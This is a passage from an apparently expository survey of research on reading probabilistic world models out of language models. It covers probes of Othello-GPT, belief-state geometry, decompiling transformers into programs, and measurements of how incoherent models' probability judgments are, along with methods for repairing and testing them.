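Every program described so far began as text that a language model wrote or as probabilities it assigned to text. The model also computes much that never appears in its output. Today's language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, a token has a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer combines with those of earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The activations depend on the text, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. If the activations represent a situation and its probabilities, or if the weights encode a readable algorithm, researchers might recover a program without asking the model to write one.

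### Probes and interventions

To look for information in activations, researchers usually train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some feature of the situation from the activations. A linear probe has the form b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the list of activations, b is the feature, and training chooses the numbers in W and c. To train a probe, they must already know the correct value of the feature for many inputs.

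If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract. The network might still not use it. To find out, researchers can change the activations so that the probe gives a different value, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes as it should. This intervention provides stronger evidence than a probe alone because it can show that the output depends on the information.

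*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both methods on the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose in a line. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Each game was just a list of squares, such as "E3", and the training data didn't include the board or the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memory cannot explain this, because a network trained on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

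The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

For the interventions, they altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They had to repeat the change at several layers because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board. In 1,000 ordinary positions, the average number of errors (illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed) was 0.12, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. In 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The unreachable positions are the more convincing test because they cannot have appeared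 in the network's training data.

The failure of the linear probes depended on how the researchers had described the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports a linear representation in the same network. As Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, probes give different results depending on whether the board is described in terms of black and white or relative to the player whose turn it is. A researcher who looks for the wrong variables can therefore miss information that the network contains.

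In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiments by training seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. They matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision and report up to 99% accuracy.

### Activations that resemble a posterior

The moves of an Othello game determine the board completely, so the network has nothing to be uncertain about. A closer match to a probabilistic program comes from hidden Markov models, which are simple programs that move at random among hidden states and write a token at each step. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, introduce the idea with one that writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats:

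```
state = "zero", "one" or "random", each with probability 1/3

"zero":    write 0,                  then move to "one"
"one":     write 1,                  then move to "random"
"random":  write 0 or 1 at random,   then move to "zero"
```

An observer sees only the digits and has to work out the state. If ηᵢ is the probability of state i so far and the next digit is x, the new probability of state j is

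η′ⱼ = Σᵢ ηᵢ P(x, j | i) / P(x)

where P(x, j | i) is the probability of writing x and moving to j from state i. Suppose the first digit is 1. State "one" accounts for this with probability 1/3 and state "random" with probability 1/6, so the program is now in "random" with probability 2/3 and in "zero" with probability 1/3. These probabilities are the belief state, and they are exactly the posterior one gets by conditioning the program on the digits and querying the state. Two more cases show what a belief state contains:

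| Digits so far | "zero" | "one" | "random" | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The three belief states give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digit after it. Shai and colleagues argue that a network must distinguish them even though it is trained only to predict the next token, because the distinction may affect its prediction one token later.

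They trained transformers with four layers and 64 activations per token at each layer, on sequences of up to ten tokens. One process generated two random digits, then a third that depended on whether the first two differed. It has five hidden states and 36 possible belief states, many of which share the same next-token prediction. A linear probe recovered the belief states, but only from all four layers together. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, and distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. In another process, with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the probe recovered this pattern from the last layer. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the recovered pattern collapsed to a point.

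This evidence comes only from probes, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like the formula above. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) has since interpreted attention as the mechanism that builds up the pattern. Shai and colleagues also point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same stream of tokens, and they expect a network to represent the smallest. So even perfect knowledge of the belief states would not reveal which of these models produced the data.

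In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models with roughly two to nine billion weights, none of them trained for the task. They prompted the language models with 20,000 letters, in the form "F Q V F Q", from each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed themselves. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model.

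Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the part of the activations that the probes read. Substituting an unrelated belief state made the predictions much worse, while targeted changes that should have preserved the predictions mostly did. This makes the case considerably stronger than it was in 2024, though they had selected processes that the models could predict well.

As a check, they trained probes on activations from one process to read the belief states that a different process of the same family would have had. These probes did better than the similarity between the two sets of belief states would explain, so a high R² does not prove that a network is tracking exactly the process the researchers have in mind.

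In all these experiments, the researchers knew the process and could calculate the correct beliefs. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B, for which the process is unknown, and found 13 groups of features with a suitable shape. Only a few groups predicted anything better than their individual features did, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

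### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual tests are too easy. They imagine Connect Four played on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

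They therefore test longer continuations. A network with a correct world model should allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state, and the compression score measures how often it does. If two sequences lead to different states, some continuation is possible after only one of them, and distinction recall measures how many such continuations the network identifies.

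The researchers trained transformers on directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and the start and end points of real taxi rides. The first training set contained shortest routes, the second contained routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third contained random walks. The largest networks had 1.5 billion weights. In the last column of the table, the researchers replaced each of the network's turns with a random legal one 10% of the time, and the network had to complete the route from there.

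| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96% of the time, and the first found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. But the map reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions included streets with impossible orientations that crossed over other streets, even under assumptions that favored the network. Correct directions with random errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors.

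The compression score is a strict measure. The researchers sampled 30 continuations of one sequence and counted a failure if the network rejected even one of them after the other sequence. If 2.3% of continuations were inconsistent everywhere on the map, the score would be only 0.50. The score also depends on a cutoff, since a continuation counts as rejected when the network gives any of its tokens a probability below 1%. Because results can be sensitive to the cutoff, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) proposes a test without one. The detour test doesn't need a cutoff either, because it measures whether the network reaches its destination.

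On the same tests, the Othello network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, so by these measures it had essentially recovered the game. Another of their networks, trained on championship games, scored 0.00 and 0.27. When 10% of its moves were replaced with random ones, it completed only 5% of games legally. Yet probes had also found the board in this network, with an error rate of 9.4% at best, so probes can succeed on a network whose behaviour is incoherent.

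Vafa and colleagues conclude that a network learns more of the underlying structure from random data than from purposeful human data. But their training data included about 180 times as many random Othello games as championship games. That difference cannot be the whole explanation, since the network trained on routes with traffic saw ten times as many routes as the one trained on shortest routes and did no better. Language models learn from text that people wrote for a purpose, but they see far more data, so neither Othello network is a close comparison.

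The researchers also gave eight language models logic puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score was 0.21, and the other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

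### Accurate orbits without gravity

A network that has learned a world model should be able to reuse it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests this by training a finished network a little further on a new task that depends on the same underlying state. The researchers first trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

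Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, and then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

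For Othello, networks were trained further on random yes-or-no labels for boards, then scored on how often they gave the same answer to two games that had led to the same board. The transformer scored 0.70, no better than one that had never seen Othello (0.71). It was also more likely to give two different boards the same answer if they allowed the same next moves. The transformer apparently carried over mostly the list of legal moves to the new task, not the position itself.

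This need not contradict the interventions of Li and colleagues, because the two experiments measure different things. The interventions show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board while predicting moves. After further training, the network may rely on some other feature instead if that feature fits the new labels more easily. The interventions therefore matter for reading the network, and the results of further training matter for relying on it in new tasks.

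A negative result also applies only to the world model that the researchers tested for. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) repeats the orbit experiment in a simplified form, with one time interval between positions instead of two. Networks that could use many past positions learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. Networks that could use only two positions computed gravitational forces internally. Two positions are enough to determine the next one under Newton's laws but too few to trace an ellipse. A test for Newton's law alone would have missed the regularity that the ellipse-fitting networks had learned.

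### From weights to code

Probes find quantities, but a program also needs the rules that connect them. Several projects have tried to recover those rules from the weights, but only for deterministic algorithms.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, started from recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running internal state. Their method, MIPS, first converts this state to whole numbers, so that the network becomes a finite table of states and transitions. It then searches for a simple formula that reproduces the table, and writes the result as Python. Suppose a network reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. Its internal state might fall into two clusters, which the method would label 0 and 1. The table would show that the label changes whenever the network reads a 1, and the whole network would reduce to

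```
state = state XOR digit
```

MIPS solved 32 of 62 small algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which wrote code in the ordinary way, solved 30, only 19 of which MIPS also solved. MIPS needs no human code to learn from, but it depends on the network's states fitting in a table of manageable size.

Researchers who try to turn transformers into programs usually target RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. They could already compile RASP programs into transformers, but recovering a program from a transformer is much harder. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoided this problem by constraining the network from the start. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), their method lets training choose only among weights that correspond to valid RASP programs. *Weights to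 Code* (2026) extends this design to networks that work with continuous quantities. Neither method can extract a program from a network that has already been trained in the normal way.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from ordinary transformers, though small ones in the style of GPT-2. They first translate the network into an equivalent program. The translation is exact if linear operations can replace the steps that rescale the activations, which is roughly true of some networks. But the program has a separate variable for every path through the layers. Each layer with h attention heads (units that each decide which earlier tokens to use) turns n variables into (h + 1)n + 1. Starting from two variables, one for the tokens and one for their positions, a network with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer,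 the size of the smallest Manhattan network, would need about 49 trillion variables.

Huang and colleagues therefore work in stages and delete every part whose removal hardly changes the output. Where possible, they replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations. For a network that reports the most common letter so far, the result could be as short as this:

```
share      = average of the letters seen so far
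prediction = the letter with the largest share
```

The method often recovered short programs of this kind from networks that still worked on inputs longer than those in training. The tasks included finding the majority, copying a sequence and matching brackets. When a network failed on longer inputs, the method found no short program, which suggests that the network had not learned a simple algorithm.

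Huang and colleagues accept a program if its top prediction agrees with the network's at every relevant position for at least 90% of inputs. A program that gives the right token a probability of 55% would pass even if the network gives it 99%. This standard is reasonable for matching brackets, which has correct answers, but not for a program that is supposed to contain a language model's probabilities, because it doesn't measure whether those probabilities match.

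Researchers have extracted only fragments from larger language models so far. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes short programs that imitate individual attention heads. The language models answered questions as well as before when these programs replaced 30–40% of the heads. However, some of those heads may not have mattered much, since the paper compares one of its results to the effect of removing parts of the network. The programs also specify only which tokens a head attends to, not what the language model knows about colds or shoulder injuries. The paper leaves a complete symbolic description of a language model to future work.

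### What a language model is ready to put into words

The methods in earlier sections capture only what a language model writes, so it matters how much of its internal processing it can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in Claude, the company's language model. They borrow the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it refers to the small part of the brain's activity that a person can report and deliberately reason with.

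Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens averages these effects over many contexts to find the concepts that the activations are "poised to verbalize". The researchers call these representations, taken together, the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists who study the global workspace in people, places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

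Once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and could recall simple facts, but it could no longer do more complex reasoning. So the J-space is involved in deliberate reasoning, while much of the processing behind an ordinary sentence happens outside it.

The lens labels activations with words and, unlike a probe, doesn't require a researcher to choose a variable first. But a list of active concepts lacks most of what a program contains. If "cold" and "cough" are both active, the lens does not show whether the language model treats one as the cause of the other, or what probability it gives either. And if simple facts can reach the output without passing through the J-space, inspecting only that space may miss some of the background knowledge that a program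 is meant to record.

### The missing program

None of this research has extracted a probabilistic program of everyday knowledge from a large language model, but the closest results each supply a different part of one. Balcells and colleagues found something like a posterior in models of realistic size, though only for meaningless letters generated by processes with a few hidden states. Huang and colleagues recovered complete rules from small networks but did not check the probabilities.

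It is unclear how to combine these methods, even for a program as small as the one about coughs. To train a probe for the probability that a patient has a cold, researchers would need to know what probability the language model should assign after each description of a patient. In the experiments with hidden Markov models, researchers calculated these probabilities from the process that had produced the text, but the process that produced human writing about illness is unknown. They could take the probabilities from a program that they or a language model had written, but then they would be using the probe to test that program, not to discover a new one.

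## Can a coherent program represent a model that contradicts itself?

Suppose someone asks a language model three questions in separate conversations. It gives a probability of 0.6 for a drought next summer, 0.5 for a ban on watering gardens if there is a drought, and 0.4 for both a drought and a ban. Each answer is reasonable, but together they break the product rule:

P(drought and ban) = P(drought) × P(ban | drought)

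The first two answers imply 0.30 for the third question. A probabilistic program that defines a proper distribution always obeys this rule, so no such program can reproduce all three answers. Whoever writes the program has to change at least one of them:

| | Drought | Ban, given a drought | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's answers | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Program that keeps the first two | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
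| Program that keeps the first and third | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Program that keeps the last two | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Nearest coherent program | 0.632 | 0.538 | 0.340 |

The last row minimises the sum of squared changes, (a − 0.6)² + (b − 0.5)² + (ab − 0.4)², where a is the probability of a drought and b is the probability of a ban given a drought. All three of the original answers change.

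All four programs remove the contradiction from the language model's beliefs, but the resulting beliefs depend on which answers were used. A coherent program cannot match all of the language model's answers where they contradict each other, and how much this matters depends on the size of the contradictions. In practice, people usually choose which answers to use without noticing that they are making a choice. A program in causal order, like the medical program, needs the probability of each cause and of each effect given its causes. Its author would use the first two answers and have no reason to ask the third question, and so would never see the contradiction.

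### Measurements of incoherence

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as whether a random day in England in 2025 would be cold, rainy, both or either. They combined the answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent set, for example

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

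Sums with more plus signs than minus signs came out above zero, as they do when people answer. Larger models produced sums closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that coherent probabilities may lie beneath these answers. In a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler, a person estimates a probability θ from N imagined cases and then moves the estimate towards one half:

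average answer = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the pull. With N = 10 and β = 1, a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.25, 0.5 stays the same and 0.7 becomes 0.67. If A has probability 0.5, "B and not A" 0.2 and "A or B" 0.7, the sum above is zero before the distortion and 0.08 after it. If language models worked like this, one could undo the distortion and write down the coherent probabilities. However, a rival theory based on random noise predicts the same pattern. The Bayesian Sampler also predicts that the answers for a statement and its negation add up to one on average, which, as described below, is not always true of language models.

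Newer models follow the best-known rules of probability more often. *OptimismBench* (2026) tests whether models make a well-known human error, giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made this error in English, while Mistral Large made it in 10% of cases. A less familiar test requires probabilities to move in one direction as a dose increases, and each of the five models tested got the direction wrong in 28–33% of cases.

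The most detailed measurements of current models come from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who tested seven models that reason before they answer. In one problem, three sources of unknown reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. Potash asked each model for the probability that the plant closes, the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. Each question went into a separate conversation. The correct answers fit together by the law of total probability:

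0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Here 0.258 is the probability that the source is careful, and 0.114 and 0.374 are the probabilities of closure in the two cases. For each problem, Potash calculated the residual, which is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer computed from the parts. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). In the drought example, the direct answer of 0.40 and the computed answer of 0.30 give a residual of 0.44. The averages below ignore the residuals' signs.

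| Model | Average residual | Part that persists when the question is reworded | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

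The average gap was less than two percentage points for the two most coherent models. All seven models were nearly exact when a simple problem stated every probability, because the task was then a calculation. The gaps were largest when the problem used words like "usually" and the claim combined several linked statements. On those problems, the average residual was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A residual of 0.80 is the difference between 50% and 69%.

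More reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. The two best models reasoned the least, and when Potash varied the wording of a question, the wording that led to more reasoning did not produce more coherent answers than the others. The study is small, with each average based on 90 problems. Its prompts also supplied the evidence, so it tests reasoning from given facts more than knowledge of droughts or colds.

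### Several probabilities for one belief

To separate unstable answers from contradictory ones, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…". GLM and Gemini have the same average residual, but GLM's residuals scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging a few answers would remove much of the residual, while Gemini's center on values other than zero. Potash measured the part of the residual that persists across wordings as a root-mean-square, which gives extra weight to large residuals and can therefore exceed the simple average, as it does for DeepSeek. This persistent part is statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

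How a researcher reads the probability also matters. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Qwen3.8-27B 160 short texts with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies to each text. They asked whether a given label applied and, separately, whether it did not apply. They read each probability both as the token probability of "yes" at the start of the reply and as a number the model wrote out. The probability that a label applies and the probability that it does not should add up to one.

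| 480 pairs of questions | Token probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of the sum minus 1 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs in which "no" was favoured twice | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs in which "yes" was favoured twice | 4 | 47 |

The same network therefore contradicts itself in opposite directions depending on whether one reads its token probabilities or its stated probabilities, and a program fitted to one set would correct different errors from a program fitted to the other. The token probabilities also varied with wording, differing by 0.106 on average between "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same thing when X, Y and Z are the only labels.

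Qwen answered without extended reasoning, and Li, He and Li cite another study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. They also tested Jev, a commercial model trained to return probabilities instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14.

A third option is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, which measures something different again. A model that puts the chance of rain at 70% could reasonably answer "yes" every time it is asked whether it will rain, giving a frequency of 100%. Counting also fails for rare answers. Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, point out that seeing an answer of probability p once takes about 1/p samples, or a million for a one-in-a-million answer.

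Researchers disagree about which of these numbers is best. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), one earlier study found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another found token probabilities better for less common questions, and a third supported using agreement among repeated answers. The paper shows that the ranking can change with the method of comparison, even for identical answers.

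Beliefs read from a model's activations are also incoherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates probabilities with probes and checks whether they meet four coherence conditions. No model satisfied all four in more than 0.206% of cases in any subject. Because tiny violations count the same as large ones, this result shows that exact coherence is rare but not how serious the violations are.

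### Repair as the purpose

The repair may help someone who wants accurate probabilities. If a model assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. If the true values are 0.7 and 0.3, the repair reduces the total squared error from 0.09 to 0.045, even though it moves the first probability away from its true value. The total error falls by the same amount whatever the true probabilities are. Zhu and Griffiths cite a general proof that for any incoherent set of judgments, some coherent set is closer to the true frequencies.

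The proof does not show that every repair reduces error. If the true values in the drought example were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the language model's answers would have a total squared error of 0.04, and the program that keeps the first two answers would have an error of 0.05. In Potash's data, the probability computed from a model's answers about the parts was closer to the truth than the model's direct answer in 39–49% of cases, depending on the model. Building a program from those answers makes them coherent, but on this evidence it does not usually make them more accurate.

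Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, use a more elaborate repair for decisions between two outcomes, such as whether to build a charging station at a particular site. The language model first lists factors that could matter, each with its possible values. It then judges random combinations of these values on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", because the researchers found it better at coarse judgments of complete cases than at precise numbers. They convert the steps to numbers, for example 20% for "unlikely" and 80% for "likely". BIRD then fits one number pⱼ to each factor value, so that

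P(outcome | all factor values) = Π pⱼ / (Π pⱼ + Π (1 − pⱼ))

comes as close as possible to 128 of these judgments. For a new site, the language model decides which factor values the description implies, and BIRD averages over the factors that the description leaves open.

The formula assumes that each factor contributes separately. With only two factors, heavy traffic and nearby shops, the language model might label a station "likely" with both, "somewhat likely" with either one and "unlikely" with neither, which BIRD converts to 80%, 60%, 60% and 20%. These judgments are coherent because they concern different kinds of site, but the formula cannot reproduce them. Its best fit is about 85%, 57%, 57% and 24%. BIRD can therefore remove coherent judgments about how factors combine, as well as inconsistencies.

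In the main test, people compared two conditions that favoured the same outcome and decided which favoured it more, or whether they were equal. The methods had to assign each condition a probability without seeing the other. BIRD achieved an F1 score of 0.59 with both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. GPT-4 with chain of thought scored 0.29, slightly worse than random guessing at 0.33. GPT-4 scored 0.54 when it could see both conditions and pick one, so it evidently could compare them but could not give comparable numbers in separate conversations.

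BIRD's advantage was smaller when the task was only to choose the more likely outcome. With Llama 3.1, it beat chain of thought by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points on three data sets. With Llama 2, it was better on one and worse on two.

Another approach is to repair the language model itself. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, found that small models gradually became more coherent when trained on text they had generated. Potash describes a current proposal, LawZero's Scientist AI, whose training would penalise inconsistent probabilities directly.

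In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to update their beliefs as an ideal Bayesian would. In their flight-booking task, an assistant recommends one of three flights, learns which one the user prefers, and repeats this for five rounds. They trained one copy of a model on the user's true choices and another on a Bayesian program's recommendations, including the reasonable mistakes it made in early rounds, when it had little evidence.

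Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activations of these models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. On new problems, the copy of Gemma 2 9B that learned from the Bayesian program matched the program's ideal choices 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other copy. The researchers then used probes to read each network's beliefs about the user's preferences and had the explicit Bayesian program choose flights using those beliefs. This raised agreement with the ideal choices to only 86% for the Bayesian-trained copy, but to 78% for the other copy, because that network was not making full use of the information in its activations.

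A coherent program built from the first network's beliefs behaves much like that network, while one built from the second network's beliefs behaves noticeably better than the network itself. Training can thus make a model easier to describe with a coherent program. However, the evidence comes from a single narrow task, and a program that describes the trained model may not accurately describe the model before training.

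### Reporting the residual

An inspector can also learn about the language model from its contradictions. One of Potash's problems is to find the probability that a battery keeps its capacity if someone charges it slowly regardless of which production line it came from. It tests the distinction between causing and observing from the medical example. DeepSeek gave correct answers about both production lines, and a program built from them gives the right result, 0.605. When asked directly, DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. The program is correct about the world here, but it doesn't reveal a mistake that a user of DeepSeek would encounter, much as the sports programs didn't reveal Llama's over-reaction to upsets.

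One remedy is to print the disagreement beside the program. For the drought, the entry would give the probability of both as 0.30 in the program and 0.40 in the language model's own answer, with a residual of 0.44. The residual can be computed without knowing the truth, and Potash found that a large one is a useful warning. Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). The direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth when the residual exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. Part of this is arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

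A residual does not show which answer to trust. When Gemini's answers disagreed strongly, the computed probability was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, but for Haiku it was closer in only 28%. Subtracting a fixed correction would not work either, because the size and direction of the persistent residuals varied from problem to problem. A residual from a single wording may also be mostly noise, as with GLM, so an inspector would want several wordings of each question. The list also covers only the questions that someone thought to ask.

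### One program for each context

A language model might also behave like several coherent programs, with the context determining which one produces the answer. The drought answers could arise in this way from two programs, one that assumes a dry region and one that assumes a wet region:

| | Drought | Ban, given a drought | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry region | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.765 |
| Wet region | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
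| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.400 |

Each program is coherent, but if the language model uses one at random in each new conversation, averaging many answers to each question gives exactly the three contradictory answers. A proper mixture of the two programs would give 0.667 for the middle question, because learning that there is a drought raises the probability of the dry region from 50% to 71%. The contradiction arises because the model picks a region in each conversation without taking the drought into account. In this case, two programs and a note about the missing update would describe the language model better than any single repaired program.

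Switching randomly between coherent programs cannot explain every contradiction. Each program gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, so the averages across programs also add up to one. Qwen's token probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 0.264 less than one on average. To match them, the choice of program would have to depend on whether the question contains a negation, and the programs would then describe reactions to phrasing more than beliefs about the world.

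There is some evidence that capable models do not need a separate program for each kind of question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 kinds of output about one unknown fact, including probabilities, recommendations and bets. They then tested whether a single number z, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers. For a yes-or-no decision of type j, they used

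log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z

where αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for all cases. For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from some answers ranked the remaining ones correctly about 80–95% of the time. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one gave no detectable improvement.

This suggests a simpler alternative to many programs. One coherent program could represent the language model's beliefs, and a short formula for each type of question could describe how the model turns a belief into an answer. A model that gives an event a probability of 60% but refuses a favourable bet on it would then be represented by one belief and a cautious betting formula. The study does not show whether this would work for whole programs, because each case involved only one yes-or-no fact, which could not reveal a violation of the product rule. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs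 changed meaningfully while it reasoned, so different conversations may still need different values of z.

Separate programs quickly become hard to read. The medical program has seven numbers, which a doctor can check in a few minutes. Ten contexts would require up to 70, plus a rule that determines which program applies, and that rule may be harder to state than the programs. If four yes-or-no features of the prompt each made a difference, there could be 16 programs. Adding contexts always improves the fit, and a separate program for every question would match the language model perfectly. But that collection would only list the model's past answers and could not predict its next one.

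## How can one test whether a program states what the language model believes?

Suppose a language model writes this program about rain and a garden path:

```
rain = flip(0.3)
wet  = flip(0.9)   if rain
       flip(0.1)   otherwise
```

The claim that a program states what the language model believes could mean three things. The weakest is that the program predicts the model's answers, so a user who asks the model about rain or wet ground gets roughly the probabilities the program computes. A stronger claim is that the program has the same structure as the model's computation, so something in the network represents rain, something else represents wet ground, and the first affects the second. The strongest is that the model uses the program when it answers. A program can predict the model's answers even if the two stronger claims are false.

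Several tests can distinguish these claims. A search of recent preprints found no study that used any of them to check a program written by a language model against that model's own beliefs. The evidence below therefore comes from related research on stated probabilities, simulators and written reasoning.

### Questions the program was not built from

A program fitted to a list of a language model's answers will match that list, so a useful test must at least include other questions. The program above implies that the path is wet 34% of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) and that the probability of rain given a wet path is 0.27 / 0.34, or 0.794. If nobody asked the language model for these two numbers before writing the program, they are predictions of how it will answer.

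Each question must be asked in a new conversation that does not contain the program, because otherwise the model can calculate the program's answer. Earlier answers can also influence later ones. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) had models revise a problem so that their own answer would change, and found that their prediction for the revised problem depended heavily on whether the original prediction was still in the context. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) calls a fresh context essential for this reason. However, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that the stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue but often incoherent across several. A program meant to describe the model in general still has to be tested against answers from separate conversations, even when they contradict each other.

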